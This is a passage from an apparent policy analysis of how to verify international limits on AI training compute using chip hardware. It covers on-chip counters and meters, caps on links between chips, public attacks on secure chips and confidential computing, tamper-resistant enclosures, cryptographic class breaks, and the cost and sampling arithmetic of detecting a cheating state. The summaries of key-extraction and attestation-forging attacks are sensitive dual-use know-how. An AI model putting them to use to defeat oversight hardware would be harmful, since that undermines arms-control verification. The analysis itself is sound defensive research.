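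Even if the certificates are truthful, the operator could delete some of them. One safeguard would be a counter in permanent memory that can only go up. If the counter stands at 120 and the operator presents 118 certificates, two are missing. The chip would sign the count with a fresh random number so the operator could not present an old reading. Chip designers could build the counter from fuses, which nobody can restore once they have blown. This counter would miss any work done while the approved software was absent, so the chip would also need the counter that records unapproved clock cycles.

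Another approach keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspecting state gives the chip a password at start-up and asks for it back later, and a correct reply shows the memory has survived. This requires less special hardware, but an accidental power cut or a necessary restart for repairs would look the same as a deliberate deletion.

Inspectors could also add up the chip-hours on the certificates and ask the operator to explain any shortfall. This method needs no permanent counter, but inspectors would have to know independently how many chips there were and how long they ran. It also needs protection against overclocking, which lets a chip do more work in an hour than its certificate implies. Baker and colleagues add the option of offline licences, under which a chip would lose some functions if nobody confirmed receipt of its certificates.

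### Counters and meters

A trustworthy count of operations might be enough to verify a limit set in FLOP, without a full record of each job. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. Engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to change their readings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the cheapest form of metering and the weakest against an adversary. He would use them in domestic regulation, where data centres cooperate.

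A purpose-built meter would be harder to fool. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and each independently checks whether a new licence is valid. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the meter would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are exposed on the chip's surface and no single barrier protects them all. Other designs put the meter in a separate guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure.

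Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development and cites work that found no functional prototypes. A cap on training runs also requires linking operations across chips and over time, which even a perfect meter would not do.

### Caps on links between chips

A hardware limit on communication could prevent some large training runs without anyone counting operations. The "fixed set" proposal, which Scher and Thiergart trace to Kulp and colleagues, would build the bandwidth limits discussed earlier into the hardware. Each small group of chips, called a pod, would have only a slow connection to the rest. Scher and Thiergart give example speeds of 400 gigabits per second inside the pod and 1 megabit per second outside.

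For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, a full set of corrections to those weights is about 1.6 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes 4 seconds at the fast speed and 18.5 days at the slow one. Conventional training exchanges corrections at every step, so it could not span two pods joined by the slow link. That link could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second at four bytes each, which is enough for many users to get answers from a model.

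Training methods that communicate less would weaken the cap. Each pod can train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. If compression reduced the exchange in this example to a hundredth of its size, it would take about 4.4 hours, and the pods could exchange updates once a day. It is uncertain how well a large model would train with such rare and coarse updates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the "pause button" proposal, warned that fixed sets could quickly become ineffective as distributed training improves. States could lower the cap in response, but a low enough cap would interfere with permitted inference.

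The size of the pod also matters, because chips keep getting faster. Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for training with 4-bit numbers. If a 72-GPU rack could sustain 40 per cent of that rate, it would perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's ceiling for a new model, in under 12 days. A cap on links between racks would not stop that run, but it would be more useful against a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take a single rack about three years.

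Inspectors would also need proof that the pod is still intact. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists two open questions: how to attest pods remotely, and how to replace a broken chip without letting the operator add extra ones. Current hardware is still far from providing this proof. The B300's owner can already confine GPUs to small groups, but Yin and Wang could not attest the routing tables that do so. Scher and Thiergart would instead rely on physical checks: a switch that inspectors can see is in the slow position, random visits, cameras and oversight of the cable supply.

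### How far to trust the chip

All of these features assume that the chip's own security holds, which Baker and colleagues doubt. They call the record of such features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. iPhones are now much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. But phone makers had years of public attacks to learn from, whereas experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

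Commercial incentives make this worse. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade companies to accept these drawbacks. Because on-chip verification uses the same chip for the work and the evidence, companies have to weigh every security improvement against the performance of an expensive product. Verification between the United States and China has the added problem of suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

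Flaws in the hardware are also hard to repair. A vendor can update most firmware, but not the start-up code that is part of the silicon, so a mistake there lasts as long as the chip does. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New designs would spread slowly too. Petrie and Aarne calculate that chips with built-in verification hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on that hardware.

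The argument for persisting with on-chip features is that only the chip has direct access to its own computations. Inspectors using power meters and network taps must infer a computation from outside, and the inspected state can exploit whatever they miss. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately give the smallest margins of error. Small margins matter most for low thresholds, such as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example, which allowed an error of only 0.3 per cent. A complete set of authentic certificates could be that accurate, but an estimate from electricity use would probably be far too imprecise.

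Ansari argues that chips don't have to be unbreakable for this purpose, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals on nuclear material. Baker and colleagues say existing features may already be secure enough, but they expect that design flaws will let a determined state get around those features unless there is a major effort to prevent it.

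## What can a state laboratory do to a secure chip?

A laboratory that attacks an attesting chip usually tries to extract its secret key or make it run unapproved firmware. With the key, the laboratory can sign false reports on any computer, while unapproved firmware can make the chip sign them itself. Researchers working in public have done both to commercial products, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment.

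### Measuring and disturbing a working chip

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. With an oscilloscope, a probe and statistical software, an analyst can sometimes work out a key from those variations. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab used about €10,000 of equipment to extract a secret signing key from an Infineon security chip inside the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to accounts. The attack took a few minutes of measurements, then hours of computation. The flaw was in Infineon's software library, and evaluators had missed it for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications.

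Other attacks disturb the chip to cause an error that the attacker can exploit. Petrie and Aarne explain that a brief change in supply voltage during secure boot can cause an unprotected chip to accept firmware with an invalid signature. Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults against AMD's server processors in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). They took control of the security processor inside the chip with cheap hobbyist electronics and extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports. Members of the same group later attacked the key store built into AMD's consumer chips, and this attack required two to three hours with the target machine.

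Lasers can cause similar faults in a much smaller area of the chip. Commercial laser stations often cost more than $100,000, but some researchers build their own for far less. In a public contest that ended in January 2025, the computer maker Raspberry Pi invited attacks on its RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot that sells for about a dollar. Kévin Courdesses, one of the winners, got past secure boot with a laser system he built himself.

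### Opening the chip

In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security consultancy, broke into an Infineon chip that many computers used to store keys. He used a focused ion beam, an instrument that images circuits at very fine scale and can cut or add connections. The project took him six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, according to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). Once he had the technique, he could reach the data in another chip in six or seven hours.

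Reports differ on the time and cost. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, says the work took about nine months, and IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* attributes the $200,000 to laboratory equipment alone. Whichever account is right, the first chip took months and the next would take less than a day. Tarnovsky also told CBS News that the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design. His result is therefore close to a class break, in which a successful attack can be repeated with little extra effort on every device of the same design, although he would still have needed each chip on his bench for several hours.

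Ion beams can also reveal stored data. The security firm IOActive used one in the Raspberry Pi contest to read the RP2350's permanent memory, which holds its secrets in microscopic fuse-like elements. A new instrument costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, but laboratories rent time on theirs by the hour. This matters for AI chips because the H100 also keeps its secret key in fuses. However, the H100 is far denser and more complex than the one-dollar RP2350, so IOActive's success does not prove that the same technique would work on it.

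### Tapping a server's memory

The cheapest attacks on confidential computing don't require opening any chips. A server's CPU exchanges data with separate memory modules over a set of connections called the memory bus, and a device inserted between them can record the traffic. The CPU encrypts that traffic, but recent Intel and AMD server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes deduce a key from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier design, though that design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory and the newer one protects up to a terabyte.

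Three teams published attacks of this kind in autumn 2025. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and British universities, used a $50 device against Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used about $1,000 of equipment to take an attestation key from an Intel server that also used DDR4. Within weeks, TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use, as The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported.

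Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with fully trusted status, and could use it to sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running unprotected GPU jobs by presenting an attestation from another computer as their own, and did not need to open the GPU. On AMD's newest server chips, they recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop attacks based on encrypted data.

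Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks like these, and neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption on existing CPUs. Chuang and colleagues (2026) expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some services that relied on confidential computing have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting only listed CPUs in known locations. Those checks help customers who trust the cloud company to guard its building, but they would help an inspecting state much less, because its rival would control the building. A list of permitted CPUs might still expose careless cheating, for instance if reports from a single CPU described more work than one server could do.

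### From public attacks to secret ones

Publicly known attacks indicate the minimum that a well-funded state can do, because it can buy the same instruments, hire people with the same skills and let them work for years. A state with a chip industry already has much of what it needs, because manufacturers use ion beams and probes to find faults in their chips.

At least one state has also taken an interest in extracting keys from secure chips. In 2015 The Intercept published documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden about an annual conference sponsored by the CIA. Researchers there had presented work on extracting keys from Apple's A4 processor, in one case by measuring its power use and in another by taking the chip apart. The documents did not show whether either method succeeded.

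The published attacks do not prove that a state can break any chip it chooses. Researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures, and several of the products they broke were cheap or had no serious protection against physical attack. Circuits have also become much smaller since 2010, which makes them harder to probe and edit. An intelligence agency may need only one key from one phone, but a state hiding a large training run might have to defeat thousands of chips. The published cases contain little evidence about work on that scale.

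Cost estimates are unreliable too. The estimate for tapping a memory bus fell by a factor of 170 once a team tried to do it cheaply. A treaty that relied on such an estimate could lose its margin of safety even if neither state made a technical breakthrough.

### Defences on the chip

Chip designers can add sensors for abnormal voltage, temperature or light, so that the chip stops working or erases its keys during an attack. They can also cover the circuits with a mesh of fine wires that triggers the same response if someone cuts it. The mesh makes an attack harder, but Tarnovsky got through the one on the chip he attacked.

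A chip can also avoid storing the key. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that derives a key from random irregularities in manufacturing, such as whether each memory cell tends to start up as a 0 or a 1. The key disappears when the power goes off, so an attacker can't read it from fuses in a chip that is switched off. But the chip must recreate the key to use it, and an attacker can take measurements then. Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues also showed in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013) that an ion beam could alter one chip to reproduce the supposedly unique pattern of another.

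Baker and colleagues write that tamper-proofing for AI chips still needs research, as do openly designed and heavily tested circuits for secure boot and confidential computing.

### Sealed enclosures

A sealed enclosure protects the whole device, including the connections between chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responding one erases the device's secrets or disables the device during the attempt.

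Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, as long as inspectors would find out if a state opened many devices. Tamper evidence would not restrain a state that had decided to break the agreement openly, because it would no longer care what inspectors found. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the hardware is also meant to prevent future misuse, the enclosure must permanently disable the AI chip before an attacker can extract its keys or bypass its rules.

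Products with this kind of protection exist, mostly for banks. The US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. The highest requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the secrets inside. It also requires protection against abnormal voltage and temperature. Laboratories have certified several thousand devices and programs under the standard, but very few have reached Level 4 overall. The best known are IBM's cryptographic cards for mainframes.

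Even that level of physical protection can't make up for a software mistake. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, a card with a Level 4 enclosure. They needed about 20 minutes of access, a circuit board costing $995 and roughly two days of computation. They exploited a weakness in the commands the card's software accepted and did not open the card, so an inspector checking the enclosure would have found nothing wrong.

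AI chips are much harder to enclose than bank cards. IBM's cards use a few tens of watts, while an H100 can use 700, and all the resulting heat has to escape through the protective layer. Liquid cooling works better than air, but its pipes need openings in the enclosure, which designers must protect as carefully as the rest. Petrie and Aarne want a design that works with both kinds of cooling, fits standard racks and barely slows the links between chips. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations demanded it and 20 per cent with support from senior leaders.

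Repairs could also give technicians a chance to tamper with hardware inside a sealed enclosure. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory over 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. Some need only a restart, but others require a technician to open the enclosure and replace a part. Operators could avoid many openings by leaving broken chips sealed and running the cluster without them, but inspectors could not easily test the growing number of chips that the operator said were broken.

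False alarms would create disputes as well as expense. Suppose one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by accident each year. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million at $30,000 each, a small loss for a cluster of that size. But inspectors would also have 100 events a year that might have been attacks, and an operator practising attacks on real devices could blame its failed attempts on faulty sensors. Baker and colleagues include tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

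### Breaking the mathematics

Physical defences are of little use if an attacker can forge signatures without the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

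The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged faster migration to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December. The same week, Cloudflare head Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most digital signatures in use rely on those two families, but no government or company has publicly confirmed which algorithms have the weaknesses.

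Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to exploit the weakness and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is less reassuring for a compute agreement, where the opponents would be national security agencies.

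The announcements did not discuss AI chips, so any consequences for verification are inferred. Someone who learned to forge signatures under the scheme built into a chip's start-up code could write firmware that every chip of that design would accept. They would not need a laboratory and would leave no marks on the chips for inspectors to find. Forged attestation reports would also pass every check. This would be a complete class break, with almost no additional cost for each chip.

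Many copies of the same safeguard on a chip would not help. According to Ansari, the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's metering design all use the same elliptic-curve signature scheme and keep their public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If that scheme failed, a single forged licence could pass the check in every block.

A signature scheme built into a chip therefore has to be replaceable, or an agreement could last only until someone breaks that scheme. The NSA's advice for other equipment supports this inference. The agency told operators to identify devices that they cannot update, and stressed that the ability to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant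 encryption for national security systems*).

In February 2025 Google disclosed a related flaw in AMD processors. The signature check for microcode, the low-level instructions that control a CPU, used a weak hash function. An attacker could load malicious microcode on servers that used AMD's confidential computing, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD released updates to correct the flaw, which would have been impossible if the mistake had been in permanent start-up code.

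Building new chips with post-quantum signatures would be sensible, but it wouldn't remove the need for replacement. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the new attack requires a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on those standards. The attack therefore has no practical effect at present, though the cryptographers expect others to improve it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme that was also designed to resist quantum computers but was not used in any production system.

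Replacing a signature scheme safely is difficult because a chip normally checks the signature on an update before installing it. If the old scheme has already failed, an attacker can forge an update and install its own key. The chip could prevent this by requiring two signatures from the start, based on different mathematics, so that one would still protect the update if the other failed. CIRG recommends such combinations for cryptography in general. In a chip for verification, both states would also have to approve a replacement, because whoever can change the scheme can also change what every chip accepts.

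Secrecy about a weakness would also give each state reason to doubt the other's signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and are restricting access to them. If China relied on signatures from American data centres, it could reasonably ask whether American agencies could forge them, and the United States could ask the same about any discovery in China. Neither state could prove that it lacked this ability. The reports each state had already stored would keep some of their value, because a forger could not alter copies in the other side's possession, but new reports would be worth little until the chips switched to a different signature scheme.

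## How costly must breaking a chip be?

A state could exceed a limit on compute by breaking governed chips, which carry hardware to prove or limit how they are used. It could also buy ungoverned chips on the black market, make its own, or keep back chips it never declared. Breaking a chip only has to cost more than the cheapest of these alternatives. More security than that would not stop a violation, because the state would already have chosen another route.

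### The cheating state's sums

Suppose the state wants n chips free of monitoring. It pays a fixed sum F to develop an attack, and then c to apply it to each chip. It also faces a probability p of discovery, which would bring a loss L, such as sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. The expected cost of the attack is

F + c × n + p × L

If an ungoverned chip costs a, including the expense of hiding it, and that route carries a probability p′ of discovery, the alternative costs

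a × n + p′ × L

This comparison leaves out the risk of discovery. At $30,000 each, 20,000 ungoverned chips would cost $600 million. If a state already owned that many governed chips, it could break them instead. If the attack cost $50 million to develop and $100 per chip to carry out, the total would be $52 million. At $20,000 per chip, the total would be $450 million, which is still cheaper than buying. Buying would be cheaper only if carrying out the attack cost more than $27,500 per chip, because development adds another $2,500 per chip.

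Breaking a chip must cost more when other ways of evading the limits get harder. If smuggled chips cost $60,000 each, the attack would remain the cheaper option until c reached $57,500. The better an agreement is at tracking chip sales and finding hidden factories, the more secure its chips therefore need to be.

In this example, the cost per chip (c) matters far more than the cost of the first break (F). Doubling F would add $50 million to the bill, while raising c from $100 to $20,000 would add almost $400 million. For a small violation, the cost of the first break matters more. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 290 chips for 100 days. Buying 290 ungoverned chips would cost $8.7 million, so no state would spend $50 million on an attack for that purpose alone. Even if each chip cost only $100 to break, the attack would be cheaper than buying ungoverned chips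 only above about 1,700 chips. A state is therefore more likely to violate a low threshold with hidden chips than with broken ones, unless an intelligence agency has already paid for the attack for some other reason.

### Raising the cost per chip

Designers can raise c by ensuring that what an attacker learns from breaking one chip does not help them break the next. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes the scattered security blocks described earlier. The main adversary he considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, over three times the price of an H100. He treats a state that openly attacks its chips as a more ambitious test.

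An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. If an ion beam could disable one block a minute, disabling half of a chip's 10,000 blocks would take 83 hours, and doing this to 20,000 chips would take 100 instruments nearly two years. The rate of one block a minute is an assumption. Petrie notes that the circuits on advanced chips are finer than most common editing tools can resolve.

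Anything the chips share can bring c back down. To limit the damage from a stolen licensing key, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and mixing in some blocks that use other signature schemes and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits and requires 50 of them with each licence. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know about half the bits and would still need roughly a year of guessing to forge a licence. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small blocks leave enough room for defences against power measurements and voltage faults. Larger blocks would take up more of the chip.

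Petrie and Aarne describe another such weakness. An enclosure could hold the key to firmware that the AI chip needs, so that opening the enclosure would make the chip useless. But a state that obtained the firmware once could run all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Enclosures that destroy the chip can raise c even when the attack is cheap. Suppose half of all attempts set off the response. Each freed chip then costs two attempts at $100 and one ruined chip worth $30,000. With the fixed cost, freeing 20,000 chips would cost $654 million, more than the price of ungoverned chips. If one attempt in ten set off the response, the total would be about $119 million. A laboratory that could practise on spare chips would try to reach that lower failure rate before attacking the rest.

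### When one chip is enough

Some attacks need only one broken chip, so making each chip expensive to break gives little protection against them. One example is the theft of an AI model that its owner allows to run only on governed chips in another country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that a thief may have to compromise just one of those chips to extract the model. Even a cost of $10 million would be small compared with the value of a model trained on hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

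One stolen signing key can also be enough for a state to submit false reports, if inspectors accept any report with a genuine signature. If inspectors also check how much work each key accounts for, the state would need many keys to cover a large training run.

Breaking one device can also compromise the traffic of others. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol for encrypting a cluster's traffic in which each device uses a single session key for everything it sends. An attacker who broke one device could read everything sent by the devices that send to it, and might be able to fake their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders also periodically sign their traffic with keys they do not share.

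### Catching tampering by random sampling

A state that tampers with thousands of chips gives inspectors thousands of chances to find one. If inspectors choose k chips at random, the probability that they detect tampering is

1 − (1 − q)^k

where q is the share of chips that the state has tampered with, multiplied by the chance that an examination notices. In a fleet of 1 million chips, 20,000 broken ones are 2 per cent. If inspectors examine 500 chips and every examination succeeds, detection is near certain. If one examination in ten succeeds, q falls to 0.002 and the probability of detection to about 63 per cent.

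The chance of detecting tampering depends heavily on the share of chips that are broken and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as inspectors examine only a small part of it. With 290 broken chips in a fleet of 100,000, inspectors who examine 500 chips would expose the tampering 77 per cent of the time if they recognise every broken chip they examine, but only about 13 per cent of the time if they recognise one in ten.

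The formula assumes that each examination has an independent chance of detecting tampering, which is doubtful against a state laboratory. "One in ten" might instead mean a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors' method can reveal this attack. All 500 examinations would then succeed or fail together, and the probability of detection would stay near 10 per cent however many chips the inspectors examined. This is the more cautious assumption, because the inspected state can practise tampering until its own experts find no marks.

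The inspectors must also choose the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that they pick chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator then produce those chips. If the operator could replace a chosen chip or report it lost without consequence, the formula would no longer apply.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine if each chip saved a snapshot of its work about once every ten days. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, they would examine 771 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or about 77,000 from a stock of 10 million. For a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need nearly 3,000 a year from the smaller stock. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help the state avoid detection, since inspectors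 would sample the same chips more often. Dividing the work among several companies would help if inspectors audited only one of them, so inspectors would have to sample across all the state's chips.

Inspectors can also start sampling at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that they oversee production and test a random one in every 1,000 finished devices, imaging at least some of those in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the probability that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. This matches the earlier example because inspectors would find one bad chip on average in both cases. If they would find three on average, the probability would be 95 per cent.

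At the same sampling rate, testing would almost certainly reveal tampering if 20,000 devices were compromised and the tests recognised every compromised device they examined. If only 100 were compromised, testing would miss the tampering more than 90 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a state could not direct compromised devices to its own data centres.

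When only a few chips in a batch have been altered, inspectors need a very large sample to find one. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on hardware Trojans (malicious changes hidden in a chip), considers tests that destroy the chips. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy 8 per cent of the batch for a 99 per cent chance of finding one. At $30,000 per AI chip, they would destroy $240 million of hardware. Fifty chips would be more than enough to steal a model, though they would add little to a large training run.

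### How much risk would deter a state?

The risk of discovery can matter more than the cost of the attack. In the first example, breaking chips saved the state $548 million compared with buying them. If breaking them added a 63 per cent risk of discovery, the expected loss would cancel that saving if discovery cost the state about $870 million. At a 10 per cent risk, discovery would have to cost about $5.5 billion.

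Arms-control analysts often accept moderate odds of detection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) studies satellites that would look for nuclear weapons in orbit. If they inspected a tenth of a constellation and recognised nine in ten of the warheads they inspected, a state with five warheads in the constellation would face a 37 per cent risk of discovery. The paper suggests that this "may be fully sufficient to deter", and adds that international nuclear inspections rest on similar reasoning. Yet the same inspections would give only 43 per cent assurance that no more than five warheads were in orbit, so a sampling rate that deters one state from cheating can still leave its rival too unsure to keep to the agreement.

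The stakes in AI could also be high enough for a state to accept such odds. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals, each of which values continued cooperation at 1 and a catastrophe or a lost race at 0. If winning an unrestricted race is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating first only if its chance of winning, when there is no catastrophe, exceeds 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. These values are guesses, and the model includes no punishment beyond the end of the agreement. It still shows why speed matters, because prompt detection keeps the cheat's chance of winning near even, while a break that removes the limits on a whole fleet of chips at once could give it a long lead.

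### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing?

Ansari sets different standards for companies, well-funded private groups and states. He accepts that a state laboratory can edit or probe one chip, but calls doing so to thousands "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". He therefore requires only tamper evidence against states.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called the FlexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate chip that checks how the AI chip is used. They want the enclosure to resist even highly motivated states, though they concede that early versions may not.

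The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Petrie and Aarne also accept tamper evidence when the hardware only has to check past use. They consider security adequate if breaking the device costs more than it is worth to most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying it raised the cost of secret violations without perfect verification. That precedent is discouraging, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

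Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not scale is plausible but unproven. Christopher Tarnovsky took six or seven hours per chip in 2010. At that rate, 100 instruments could process 20,000 chips in about two months. If each instrument cost $2 million, the equipment would add $10,000 per chip, well below the price of a new chip. Modern AI chips are much harder to edit, but Petrie and Aarne say that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

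Neither standard helps much against a class break in software or cryptography. Forged firmware signatures leave nothing for inspectors or an enclosure to detect, so q in the sampling formula would be zero. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a firmware flaw might let an attacker compromise many devices very quickly. They consider this especially dangerous when chips enforce rules automatically, because the state that found the flaw could exceed the limits while its rival's chips remained restricted. If the chips only report on their use, the rival can at least use its own chips for forbidden work once it discovers the violation.

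Both standards also fail to prevent supply-chain compromise, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. A factory can build a weakness into every chip at almost no cost per chip, and even the best enclosure would not remove it. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of chips. This works best against a change made to the whole production run, since inspecting a few chips would then be enough if imaging could reveal the change.

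Comparing chips with their design would not expose a weakness in the design itself. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing an enclosure could steer the work towards a version that is vulnerable to one type of laser attack. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. But the chips' owner would then have to worry about what its rival had put inside the enclosures.

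Authorised attacks could provide better evidence about costs. Aarne and Petrie propose giving researchers randomly selected devices to break, and rewarding intelligence agencies for compromising the production process. A successful attack would put an upper limit on the cost. A failed attack would be weaker evidence that the cost is high, because an agency with a cheaper method might prefer to keep it secret.

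Some doubt about c would therefore remain. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states may stop relying on chip monitoring if they merely think subversion is likely enough. They could then demand to see every workload in full or, as a last resort, demand an inspected shutdown like the one in the draft treaty.

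## Can chips made by the inspected state be checked?

The risk that a factory will build a weakness into its chips is greatest when the inspected state controls the factory. The problem is most pressing with China, which is replacing American AI chips with its own.

### China's AI chips in late 2026

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading foundry (a company that makes chips that other firms design), manufactures the newest models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

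Allowing for this, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even so, if all those chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could together perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold in the proposals compared earlier, in about a month.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*), but it depends on SMIC for manufacturing and on scarce memory. Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market by June (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, is due on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). Huawei is also building its own factories (SemiAnalysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

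China does not yet make every part of its AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026 and estimates that two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips this year.

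Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, is more doubtful and wrote in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the source. CXMT has the money to expand. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, a report in Chinese state media, puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about seven times that of a year earlier. If China does replace the remaining foreign parts, inspectors will no longer be able to check Huawei's account of its chips against foreign suppliers' records.

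### Control of every stage

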